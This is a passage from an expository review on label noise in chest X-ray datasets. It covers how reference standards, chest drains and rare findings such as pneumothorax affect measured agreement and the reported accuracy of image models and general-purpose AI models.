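Agreement on positives leaves out images that both sources mark negative. It is twice the number of images that both sources mark positive, divided by the total number of positive marks from the two sources. This is the F1 formula, but without treating either source as the truth. In Copenhagen, it was 53% for pneumothorax. It also depends on prevalence, because false positives still come from the large group of patients without the finding. Researchers who want to compare labels across datasets need to report sensitivity and specificity, or all four counts from the two-by-two table.

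### Pneumothorax in the CheXpert reports

Jain and colleagues compared a radiologist's labels for the 500 report impressions in the CheXpert test set with the panel's labels for the images. For pneumothorax, 13 studies were positive only in the report and one was positive only on the image.

Calculating the PPV also requires the number of studies in which the panel saw a pneumothorax. The test set has 668 images of 500 patients, according to Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021), in *Structured dataset documentation*. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which tests whether AI models can point to findings on these images, counts 10 with a pneumothorax. At most 10 studies were therefore positive. With exactly 10, the counts are:

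| | Panel: pneumothorax | Panel: no pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report label positive | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Report label negative or blank | 1 | 477 | 478 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The report labels and the panel agree on 97.2% of the studies, but the labels' PPV is 41%. Kappa is 0.55 and agreement on positives is 0.56. The report labels have 90% sensitivity and 97.3% specificity, so these results are nearly the same as in the invented example with 2% prevalence.

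The true PPV may be lower than 41%. If some of the 10 images came from the same study, there were fewer than 10 positive studies, and eight positive studies would give a PPV of 35%. The counts also treat uncertain report labels as agreeing with the panel, which can only raise the PPV. Because there were only 22 positive report labels, the 95% interval is wide, from 23% to 61%.

Comparing pneumothorax with pleural effusion shows how much of this is due to rarity. The panel saw an effusion in 104 of the same 500 studies. The report labels for effusion had a sensitivity of 89%, almost the same as for pneumothorax, and a specificity of only 84%, much lower than for pneumothorax. Their PPV was still higher, at 59%, because effusion was more common. If pneumothorax had been as common as effusion, its report labels would have had a PPV of about 90%.

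Many agreement studies omit pneumothorax because they have so few cases. Jain and colleagues calculated kappa only for findings that the panel had marked in at least 50 studies. CheXpert's creators chose the five findings in its official evaluation for their clinical importance and their prevalence in the validation set, according to Pham and colleagues. Pneumothorax can be an emergency, so the creators presumably left it out because only 8 of the 234 validation images show one.

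Studies that include pneumothorax give unstable results. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, GPT-5 located between 10% and 30% of pneumothoraces depending on the prompt, a difference of two images.

### What rarity leaves unexplained

Rarity cannot explain why the PPV differs between datasets with a similar share of positive labels. The first column below comes from counts in *Searching for Pneumothorax in Half a Million Chest X-Ray Images* (2020). The second column gives Oakden-Rayner's result for ChestX-ray14 and the average of the two Edinburgh experts' results for the other datasets. The last column is an estimate that assumes 90% of cases are labeled positive, though a different assumption would hardly change it.

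| Dataset | Frontal images with a positive label | Labels confirmed | Specificity of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 4.7% | 90% | 99.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 4.7% | 35% | 96.9% |
| CheXpert | 9.3% | 30% | 93.3% |

ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR have the same share of positive labels but very different PPVs. Because pneumothorax is rare, a drop in specificity of less than three percentage points can produce that difference. The drop could come from the labeler, the reports or the standards of the people checking the labels.

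CheXpert needs more explanation because its labels appear to be less specific than a radiologist's reading of the reports in its test set, which had a specificity of 97.3%. Uncertain labels can't explain much of this difference, since the training set has 19,448 images labeled positive for pneumothorax and only 3,145 labeled uncertain. Even if Rafferty and Rajan counted uncertain labels as positive, only about three of their 20 CheXpert pneumothorax images would have been uncertain, compared with about 15 for pneumonia.

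Misread denials probably account for more. CheXpert's training set has 56,341 images with an explicit negative for pneumothorax. If the labeler missed 9% of denials, as it did in the Boston reports, it missed them for about 5,600 more images. Even if it labeled all of these positive, they would make up 29% of the positives, far below the 60% to 80% that the Edinburgh experts rejected. The labeler may have missed a larger share of denials in Stanford's reports, but some of the difference probably comes from the images and the patients.

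### Thin lines and patients lying down

In a standing patient, the air in a pneumothorax usually rises to the top of the chest. The edge of the lung then appears as a thin white line with no lung markings beyond it. A skin fold or rib edge can look similar. When the patient lies on their back, the air moves to the front of the chest and may lie over the lung without producing a visible edge.

Rudolph and colleagues used 6,258 radiographs of patients lying down, including 1,476 with a pneumothorax on one side. In 616 of the pneumothorax images (42%), the gap between the lung and the chest wall was less than 1 cm at its widest. Two medical students labeled the images and marked roughly 10% to 20% of cases as questionable, for a radiology resident to review. On the 563 upright emergency radiographs, doctors chose one of the three middle scores for pneumothorax in only 0.7% of their answers.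 This difference is partly due to the readers' experience and partly to the many upright images without a pneumothorax, where a confident "no" is easy. Still, it suggests that agreement measured on upright patients won't hold for intensive care.

Low resolution can also hide a thin pleural line, as it hides small nodules. Images in CheXpert's small version are about 390 by 320 pixels, so each pixel covers roughly 1 mm of the patient. A line that the reporting radiologist saw on the original may no longer be visible.

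### Collapses known from earlier images

In the CheXpert test set, 13 studies are positive for pneumothorax only in the report and one is positive only on the image. This imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

Jain and colleagues don't explain the pneumothorax cases. Access to earlier images helps explain the extra effusions and edema in the reports, and it probably matters for pneumothorax too. A radiologist who saw a large pneumothorax yesterday knows where to look today and may report a sliver of air that the panel would overlook or dismiss. Showing the panel the earlier images would test this.

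Follow-up images could also explain why positive labels are more common in CheXpert's training set than in its test set, which has only one study per patient. In the training set, the roughly 5% of patients with more than ten images supply 29% of the images. Doctors often repeat radiographs of patients with a pneumothorax to check whether the lung has re-expanded, so these patients may contribute many positive labels, including some for small pneumothoraces that remain.

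The German study also suggests that labels extracted accurately from reports can still lack information about the image. The program made very few extraction errors, but a model trained on its labels had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.934 for one trained on manual labels from multiple readers.

### Chest drains

Many patients labelled positive for pneumothorax have already had treatment. Of the 1,476 pneumothorax patients in Munich, 73% had a chest drain, compared with 13% of patients without one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found that 80% of pneumothorax cases in the ChestX-ray14 test set had a chest drain.

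A drain can lower or raise agreement. It removes the air, so the report may mention a small remnant that an image reader cannot see. But a reader who sees the drain knows that the patient probably had a pneumothorax and on which side to look. In ChestX-ray14, the second effect seems to have been stronger, because the PPV was 90% for labels on images with a drain and 60% for those without. Rafferty and Rajan don't report how many of their images showed a drain, so a different mix of treated and untreated patients could explain some of the conflict between the two audits.

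Drains also let a model score well without recognizing the pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a public copy of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

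Label errors alone could produce almost the same gap, so it doesn't prove that the model relied on drains. The labels were also less accurate for images without a drain. Suppose a model scores every real pneumothorax above every other image, and scores wrongly labeled images the same way as other negatives. If 90% of the positive labels are right, its AUROC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.95. If 60% are right, it is 0.80.

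The Munich test is more convincing because Rudolph and colleagues had their own labels for both pneumothorax and drains, and could compare patients in whom the drain would help CheXNet with those in whom it would mislead the model. As Fytas and colleagues point out, AUROC does not change just because a finding is rarer, so prevalence doesn't distort these comparisons.

| Images with a pneumothorax | Images without one | CheXNet's AUROC |
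|---|---|---|
| Lying down, with a drain | Lying down, no drain | Up to 0.875 |
| Lying down, gap over 2 cm, with or without a drain | Lying down, with or without a drain | 0.818 |
| Lying down, no drain | Lying down, with a drain | 0.483 to 0.593 |
| Upright, no drain | Upright, no drain | 0.719 |

The presence of a drain appears to have affected the model's output, because the first and third rows should otherwise be similar. The model did little better than guessing when only the patients without a pneumothorax had a drain. It did no better on large pneumothoraces in that test, with an AUROC of 0.550 for gaps over 2 cm and 0.593 for gaps under 1 cm. On the upright images, radiology residents scored 0.964 and residents from other specialties 0.837, both well above the model.

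The benchmark label may be correct for every patient with a drain, but these patients' doctors already know about the pneumothorax. A patient with an untreated pneumothorax may be in danger, yet an average over both groups mostly measures performance on the treated patients.

In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) describe a system that outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It also identifies different types of chest tube. The system performed about equally well with and without tubes, and it found pneumothoraces that had been missed in a large collection of radiographs.

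### Datasets with drain labels

Researchers need drain labels to run these tests, but CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 were released without them. CheXpert's "support devices" label is too broad to replace them because it also covers pacemakers and many other devices. As a result, it is positive for 60% of the images labeled positive for pneumothorax and 52% of all images.

Cheplygina and colleagues created NEATX, a set of tube labels for existing datasets. Two of the researchers, who had no medical training, studied annotation guides, then labeled the images independently. They kept the ChestX-ray14 labels only where both were certain.

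| Images | Source of the labels | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax cases | A radiologist, for drains | 1,592 |
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax cases | NEATX, for drains | 3,543 |
| PadChest | NEATX, for drains and three other types of tube | 1,011 |

The NEATX drain labels for PadChest agreed with the dataset's own labels with a kappa of 0.72. A detector trained on the NEATX labels for ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of about 0.90 against held-out radiologist labels. People without medical training can apparently label drains well enough to train a detector, even though radiologists struggle to agree on pneumothorax itself. Cheplygina and colleagues warn against using non-expert labels to claim that one model is better than another.

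Two 2026 studies used detectors to extend drain labels to more images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained its detector on a small labeled part of CheXpert. The detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the study kept only its most confident predictions. The study also used SIIM-ACR, which outlines each pneumothorax and has drain labels for some images. The study then built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, to examine how models learn to use drains as a shortcut.

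In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a drain detector and trained it on NEATX. The detector found every drain in the NEATX test images, with an accuracy of 97.1%, and the researchers then applied it to ChestX-ray14 and several outside datasets. The ChestX-ray14 images in NEATX all have a pneumothorax label, so drains are common among them. If half of the test images had a drain, the detector's specificity was about 94%, and about half of its positive labels would be false in a dataset where 5% of images show a drain.

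## How far can a reported accuracy be trusted when labels are this unreliable?

Accuracy measured against unreliable labels can be too low or too high, depending on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the labels. Published scores show signs of both problems. Random label errors pull every score toward chance level, so even a perfect model looks mediocre. But if the errors follow a pattern visible in the image, a model can learn that pattern and score well without recognizing the disease.

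### What random errors do to a score

Suppose the label errors are unrelated to the model's score, so the model scores a clear lung wrongly labeled "pneumonia" no differently from any other clear lung. Let A be the AUROC the model would get with correct labels, and let the negative predictive value (NPV) be the share of negative labels that are correct. AUROC compares pairs of images, one labeled positive and one labeled negative. Each label can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of pair.

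| Image labeled positive | Image labeled negative | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | Finding absent | PPV × NPV | A |
| Finding present | Finding present | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| Finding absent | Finding absent | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 0.5 |
| Finding absent | Finding present | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | 1 − A |

In the middle two rows, the images don't truly differ, so the model can only guess. In the last row the labels are the wrong way round, and a good model usually loses the comparison. Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and simplifying gives:

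measured AUROC − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A perfect model has a true AUROC of 1, so its measured AUROC is (PPV + NPV) / 2. This is the maximum for any model if the errors are random. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) uses an equivalent formula in reverse to recover a model's true AUROC after data owners flip some labels to protect privacy.

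Sensitivity has a similar formula. The model flags real cases at its true sensitivity and wrongly labeled images at its false positive rate:

measured sensitivity = PPV × true sensitivity + (1 − PPV) × (1 − true specificity)

The next table compares a finding whose labels have a PPV of 40% with one whose labels have a PPV of 90%. The NPV is 98% for both. The good model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% and a true AUROC of 0.95.

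| | PPV of 40% | PPV of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, measured sensitivity | 40% | 90% |
| Perfect model, measured AUROC | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Good model, measured sensitivity | 42% | 82% |
| Good model, measured AUROC | 0.67 | 0.90 |

With the worse labels, the good model appears slightly more sensitive than the perfect one because some of its false alarms fall on images wrongly labeled positive and are counted as correct.

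Wrong negative labels lower the ceiling just as much as wrong positive ones. Among the radiologist's report labels for the CheXpert test set, those for cardiomegaly, which reports often omit, have a PPV and an NPV of 77%, so the ceiling is 0.77. Those for pleural effusion include more false positives, with a PPV of 59% and an NPV of 97%, but the ceiling is almost the same, at 0.78.

### Models that score above the ceiling

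The Edinburgh audit measured PPV but not NPV, so the ceilings below assume that every negative label is correct. This assumption makes the ceilings as high as they can be. Each PPV is the average of the two experts' acceptance rates.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, PPV | MIMIC-CXR, ceiling | CheXpert, PPV | CheXpert, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 83% | 0.91 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Cardiomegaly | 88% | 0.94 | 58% | 0.79 |
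| Pleural effusion | 63% | 0.81 | 68% | 0.84 |
| Pneumonia | 43% | 0.71 | 25% | 0.63 |
| Pneumothorax | 35% | 0.68 | 30% | 0.65 |
| Lung cancer | 23% | 0.61 | 35% | 0.68 |
| Average | 55% | 0.78 | 49% | 0.75 |

Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven image models on each dataset and tested them on held-out images, using the dataset's own labels. On both datasets, six of the seven beat the average ceiling. The best reached an average AUROC of 0.893 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.848 on CheXpert.

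The excess must come at least partly from the three worst labels. Even if the best MIMIC-CXR model had scored a perfect 1.0 on "No Finding", cardiomegaly and effusion, it would have needed an average of 0.79 on the other three to average 0.893 across all six, and none of those three has a ceiling above 0.71. Therefore, either the label errors aren't random or the audit's PPVs are too low.

The models may have learned cues that correlate with the labeling errors. To reach 0.893, a model that ranked every real case above every labeled-negative image would also have to rank the images wrongly labeled positive above the labeled-negative ones about 76% of the time. This is plausible if the patients in the wrongly labeled images differ from the rest. A report is most likely to deny pneumonia when the doctor suspected it, and such a patient may have other abnormalities. Almost half of the MIMIC-CXR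 images in the experiment were labeled "No Finding", so a model could raise its score a lot just by telling sick patients from well ones.

Models can also easily pick up cues unrelated to disease. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify which of four datasets an image came from, and it was almost always right (F1 of 0.993). They suggest that it used text markers, scanner differences and image processing. This shows that the images contain such cues, but it doesn't prove that the cues correlate with label errors within one hospital.

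The models did very badly on images from other hospitals. The one that scored 0.893 on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.510 on CheXpert, and the best CheXpert model scored 0.848 on CheXpert but 0.561 on MIMIC-CXR. The same program labeled both datasets, so a change of labeler can't explain the drop. Models that had learned to recognize the six conditions should have done much better than guessing. However, Cohen's group found that several findings transferred well between datasets, so some of the drop may come from how the Edinburgh team prepared the images.

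If learned cues are the main explanation, 0.893 overstates how well the model recognizes disease and is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

Alternatively, the audited images may have had worse labels than the dataset as a whole. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. For the ceiling to reach 0.893, about 94 of the 120 MIMIC-CXR labels would have to be right, and the experts accepted only 62 and 71. A biased selection could produce a gap that large, but Rafferty and Rajan say only that the sample was stratified by label. If the selection was biased, the labels are better than the audit suggests and the model's score may be about right.

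The experts may also have missed real findings, since they had less information than the reporting radiologists. If so, both the labels and the models would deserve more trust than the audit implies. But the original reports mostly supported the experts, so missed findings can explain only a small part of the excess.

Learned cues seem the most likely of the three. Scoring the models on the audited images against both the dataset's labels and the experts' answers would test this directly. Models that had learned the labels' errors would score lower against the experts' answers.

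### CheXNet and its successor

ChestX-ray14 allows a finding-by-finding comparison of accuracy against two kinds of labels. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) scored their model on all 14 findings against the dataset's report-derived labels. A year later, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* described a successor, CheXNeXt, which also learned from report-derived labels but was scored on 420 images against the majority vote of three chest specialists.

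The ceilings below use the PPVs from Oakden-Rayner's review under its permissive rule and again assume that every negative label is correct. The last column applies the AUROC formula to CheXNeXt's score to predict what CheXNeXt would have scored against the report-derived labels if the errors in those labels were random.

| Finding | Ceiling | CheXNet, report-derived labels | CheXNeXt, specialists' labels | Predicted for CheXNeXt, report-derived labels |
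|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Fibrosis | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Edema | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Hernia | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
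| Infiltration | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Atelectasis | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Nodule | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Consolidation | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Pleural thickening | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

For pneumothorax, atelectasis, nodule and consolidation, the prediction is within about 0.02 of CheXNet's actual score. Random label errors may therefore have made CheXNet look worse on these findings than it was. The comparison is rough because CheXNeXt, which combined ten networks and used larger images, was probably the better model.

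Emphysema is the clearest case of a model learning label errors. Only 14% of the emphysema labels were right, yet CheXNet scored 0.94 against them. It could have done this by detecting air under the skin, which most of the labeled patients had, without learning much about the lung disease. Against the specialists' labels, CheXNeXt scored 0.70 for emphysema, and practicing radiologists scored 0.91.

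The CheXNeXt paper suggests that emphysema is hard for the model to detect because it affects both lungs evenly, and it recommends more labeled training data. More labels of the same kind would probably make the model better at detecting subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, rather than the lung disease.

The same pattern is milder for cardiomegaly. CheXNet scored above the ceiling, but CheXNeXt did worse than radiologists (0.83 against 0.89). A model could use signs of known heart disease as a shortcut, and Rafferty and Rajan note that pacemakers can be such a shortcut in CheXpert.

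### What an average hides

An average over findings can be high even when the model does poorly on one of them. A model that scores 0.95 on five findings and 0.60 on the sixth averages 0.89, about the same as the best MIMIC-CXR model in Edinburgh. Rafferty and Rajan publish only averages over their six labels, so a reader can't tell how well any of the models did on pneumonia, or whether any exceeded that label's ceiling.

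Averages over patients have the same problem. One of the Edinburgh models scored 0.848 on CheXpert overall, but 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.597 for those under 40. Rafferty and Rajan attribute such gaps to the datasets having few patients in some age groups. That can't be the whole reason, because 63% of their PadChest images are of patients over 65, and scores were still lower for that group than for patients aged 40 to 64 (0.824 against 0.966). Label errors may be more common at some ages, but the audit was too small to measure this.

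Accuracy, the share of images a model gets right, hides failures on rare findings just as percent agreement does. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 97.8% accurate on the CheXpert test set.

### Wrong labels in training

Errors in training labels usually do less harm than errors in test labels, partly because the model that ranks images best by the flawed labels also ranks them best by the correct ones. This holds as long as PPV and NPV add up to more than 1, because under the AUROC formula a higher true AUROC then always gives a higher measured one.

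Several theoretical papers prove versions of this. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that training to maximize AUROC on randomly flipped labels leads toward the same goal as training on clean ones. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an astronomy paper, shows that ideal classifiers built from noisy and clean labels separate the classes equally well, and only the cut-off between positive and negative needs correcting. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the AUROC result to many kinds of error that depend on the individual case, such as more frequent mistakes on borderline images. These results apply to ideal models or unlimited data, and real training falls short of those conditions.

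Unlike with training labels, adding more test labels doesn't compensate for their errors. If the labels have a PPV of 40% and an NPV of 98%, a perfect model would score about 0.69 whether the test had a thousand images or a million, and the larger test would only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong score.

A model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. CheXNet, for example, had an F1 of 0.435 for pneumonia on 420 images read by four radiologists. According to Oakden-Rayner, the original ChestX-ray14 labels had an F1 of 0.288, apparently on the same test. CheXNet was trained on more than 98,000 images, and many of the individual errors in the labels probably canceled out.

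In *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (2019), researchers flipped only the training labels of a medical dataset and scored the model against clean labels. The AUROC was 0.924 with clean training labels and fell as they flipped more labels, but the model still classified many images correctly when half the labels of one class were wrong.

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested how far this tolerance goes. Their benchmark, LNMBench, uses seven medical datasets to compare ordinary training with ten methods designed to cope with wrong labels. For some datasets, they added the label errors themselves. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training on bowel tissue images in nine classes, scored against clean labels.

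| Errors added to the training labels | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94% | 84% |
| 50%, random | 94% | 52% |
| 20%, depending on the image | 93% | 86% |
| 50%, depending on the image | 77% | 57% |

With half the labels randomly wrong, the model still reached 94% accuracy before it began to memorize the errors. Errors that depended on the image did more damage at the same error rate. Ma and colleagues created these by using another model's predictions to choose wrong labels that resembled real confusions. Report-derived chest labels probably have many errors of this kind, since radiologists are most likely to hedge or disagree when two conditions look alike.

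Ma and colleagues trained models on CheXpert's report-derived labels and tested them on the radiologists' labels. They used five findings, counted uncertain labels as negative and kept only training images with a single finding. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training and some of the alternatives. The middle column shows the accuracy of the version of each model that scored best on a separate set of flawed labels, which is how a developer without clean labels would have to choose.

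| Training method | Best version on the test set | Version chosen with flawed labels | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% | 34% | 37% |
| SCE (less sensitive to confident contradictions) | 49% | 38% | 40% |
| DivideMix (ignores labels that look wrong) | 34% | 34% | 21% |
| DISC (also corrects some labels) | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| DISC with Ma and colleagues' changes | 45% | 41% | 41% |

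Most of the methods did worse than ordinary training. DivideMix and similar methods treat a label as suspect if the model has trouble learning it. Rare findings are also hard to learn, so these methods can discard correct labels for the findings that have the fewest. Ma and colleagues examined three of the methods by finding, and all three beat ordinary training only on the most common finding. Some methods got every case of certain findings wrong. Ma and colleagues' own changes, which include different confidence thresholds for common and rare findings, raised accuracy, but only to about 41%.

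The accuracies are low partly because the task is artificial. A patient can have edema and an effusion at once, but the models were trained on images that each had only one of the five findings. The results are therefore not comparable with AUROCs from other studies.

The gap between the first two columns shows another way that wrong labels outside the training set cause harm. Using flawed labels to choose a version of the ordinary model led to one that was nine points less accurate than the best available. That gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the best version in the first column was chosen using the test set itself.

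### "Better than radiologists"

Rajpurkar and colleagues reported in 2017 that CheXNet detected pneumonia better than practicing radiologists. Its F1 score was higher than the four radiologists' average of 0.387 but lower than the best radiologist's score of 0.442.

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested CheXNet without an independent answer for whether each patient had pneumonia. They compared each reader's labels with those of every other reader, one at a time, and averaged the results, so the scores measured agreement among readers. CheXNet counted as one of the readers, so a radiologist's score depended partly on agreeing with CheXNet.

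A model has an advantage in such a test because it learns from thousands of reports by many radiologists and can approximate their average opinion. Suppose each radiologist independently departs from the usual opinion on 20% of images. Two radiologists will then agree on 68% of images (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always gives the usual opinion will agree with each radiologist on 80%. The model scores 12 points higher than every radiologist, even if the usual opinion is often wrong about the disease.

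The CheXNeXt study compared its model with nine radiologists, scoring both against the vote of the three separate specialists. The model was significantly better on atelectasis, worse on cardiomegaly, emphysema and hernia, and not significantly different on the other ten findings. But the specialists had no patient history, side views or CT scans, so the atelectasis result means that the model came closer than the radiologists to what three specialists would call atelectasis on a single image. The study also notes that radiologists don't always treat atelectasis as important in practice.

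Label definitions also affected the comparison. CheXNeXt detected 75% of masses and the board-certified radiologists detected 50%, but the radiologists had often seen the mass and labeled it a nodule. When the researchers merged the two categories, the radiologists' sensitivity rose to 67% and the model's was 72%, which reduced the model's lead from about 26 points to 6.

Claims like these are more convincing when the reference standard isn't based on similar readers' opinions of the same image, and when the readers know which definitions it uses.

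### Scoring by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that researchers report scores separately for images on which experts agree and images on which they don't. They compare an expert's answer to a biased coin toss. They assume that if three of five radiologists favor an answer, another radiologist has a 60% chance of giving it too. An expert's expected accuracy is then p, the share of votes for the majority answer.

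The expected F1 also depends on prevalence, m:

expected F1 = 2 × m × p / (2 × m × p + 1 − p)

An expert who agrees with the majority 80% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.80 if half the images are positive, but only 0.14 if 2% are positive. A low F1 for a rare finding is therefore compatible with normal expert skill. On images that split the panel 3 to 2, experts agree with the majority 60% of the time on average, so the chance of an expert reaching 80% accuracy on 100 such images is about 1 in 60,000.

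They tested the idea on the CheXpert test set, using the majority vote of a five-radiologist panel as the reference. They scored several AI systems and the three radiologists outside the panel against that vote. The AI systems were general-purpose models, asked plainly whether the patient had each condition. The table gives F1 scores for three findings.

| Finding | Panel's vote | Images | Radiologists | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Preview |
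|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Support devices | Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Support devices | All images | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Lung opacity | 3 to 2 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Lung opacity | Unanimous | 269 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Lung opacity | All images | 500 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | 3 to 2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
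| Cardiomegaly | Unanimous | 162 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Cardiomegaly | All images | 500 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Gemini 3 seems nearly as good as the radiologists at detecting cardiomegaly when all images are counted, but its F1 is half of theirs on the images where the panel agreed. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that disagreement in the reference standard can hide a model's weaknesses. They mention earlier claims of expert-level performance on CheXpert that rested on a similarly small gap, with an F1 of 0.60 for the model and 0.62 for the radiologists.

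Support devices provide better evidence for this than cardiomegaly. The unanimous group for devices includes 158 positive images, and the models labeled 72% of the whole group correctly, compared with 98% for the radiologists. The unanimous group for cardiomegaly has only six positive images, so a few false positives among the other 156 are enough to lower F1 sharply. The models' accuracy on that group was still 90% and 91%.

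Disagreement also made the models harder to tell apart. Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous images, but the older Gemini 2.5 appeared slightly better on the images the panel disagreed on. Elangovan and colleagues advise against ranking models by a single overall score when even experts score below about 80%.

For the other six findings, the table compares Gemini 3 with the radiologists on all 500 studies. The expected F1 comes from the coin-toss formula.

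| Finding | Positive images | Expected F1 for an expert | Radiologists | Gemini 3 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Edema | 78 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Consolidation | 29 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Pneumonia | 11 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The radiologists came close to the expected values, which supports the method. Gemini 3 nearly matched them on pneumonia and consolidation, but this is weak evidence of its ability, because the cases were so few and so disputed that even experts could hardly score well on them. Its largest shortfall was on enlarged cardiomediastinum, perhaps because the question included no definition to show how broadly the panel had applied the term.

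OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do. The scores also can't be compared directly with the Edinburgh AUROCs of up to 0.893, which use report-derived labels and come from models trained on the same dataset. A model that wasn't trained on a hospital's labels cannot have learned their errors, and it may score lower for that reason alone.

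Separating images by agreement has limits, because unanimous images tend to be the obvious ones. A model can do well on them and still fail on the faint signs a doctor might want help with. Unanimous labels can also be wrong, even when they come from five radiologists.

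## Which reference standards are more reliable, and for which findings?

Several radiologists reading the same image make a good reference standard for findings that a radiograph shows clearly, such as a large pleural effusion. Labels for pneumonia and lung cancer need evidence from outside the image, because extra readers can't recover information that the radiograph didn't capture.

| Reference standard | Procedure | Cost | Findings it suits |
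|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Three or more radiologists label each image separately, and the majority decides | Three or more readings per image | Pleural effusion, support devices, pneumothorax in upright patients |
| Adjudication | Readers who disagree exchange comments and label the image again | Up to nine readings per image with three readers and two rounds | Fracture, pneumothorax, and cardiomegaly once readers share a cut-off |
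| Spread of opinion | The dataset keeps every reader's vote | Same as a vote, but preferably five or more readers | Borderline cardiomegaly, small effusions, consolidation |
| CT or tissue | A radiologist labels the image with a CT scan at hand, or a biopsy shows whether a lesion is cancer | A scan or biopsy for each patient | Lung cancer (tissue), nodules, small effusions, pneumothorax, the opacities of pneumonia |
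| Clinical follow-up | Researchers link the image to the patient's later diagnosis | Weeks to years of waiting, and access to records | Lung cancer, pneumonia |

Even the least demanding of these standards takes a lot of specialist time. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 103,592 readings of 50,312 CheXpert images from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The average reading took 6.9 minutes. At that pace, three readings of each image in a 2,000-image test set would take 690 hours. Labeling alone should be faster, because these readers also explained their reasoning aloud and traced where they were looking.

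### Combining several readers

A vote removes mistakes that one reader makes and the others don't. This helps most with rare findings. The earlier pneumothorax example had 2% prevalence, 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Suppose that every reader is this accurate and that readers make mistakes independently.

| Rule for a positive label | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader says yes | 90% | 97% | 38% |
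| At least one of three says yes | 99.9% | 91.3% | 19% |
| At least two of three say yes | 97.2% | 99.7% | 88% |

The 88% is a best case because all three readers can misread the same skin fold, and a vote doesn't correct mistakes they share.

Duggan and colleagues found that their two panels agreed more than single readers did, and they recommend a different rule for each kind of finding. They suggest the "at least one" rule for fractures and, to a lesser extent, pneumothorax, because missing either can harm a patient. For edema and cardiomegaly, they advise readers to agree on a cut-off first and then discuss disagreements. They think a majority vote may be enough for nodules and types of opacity, though these may need another imaging test. Their advice on pneumothorax is reasonable for their sample, to which they had added abnormal cases, but judging by the table, the "at least one" rule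 would probably produce mostly false positives in an ordinary clinic.

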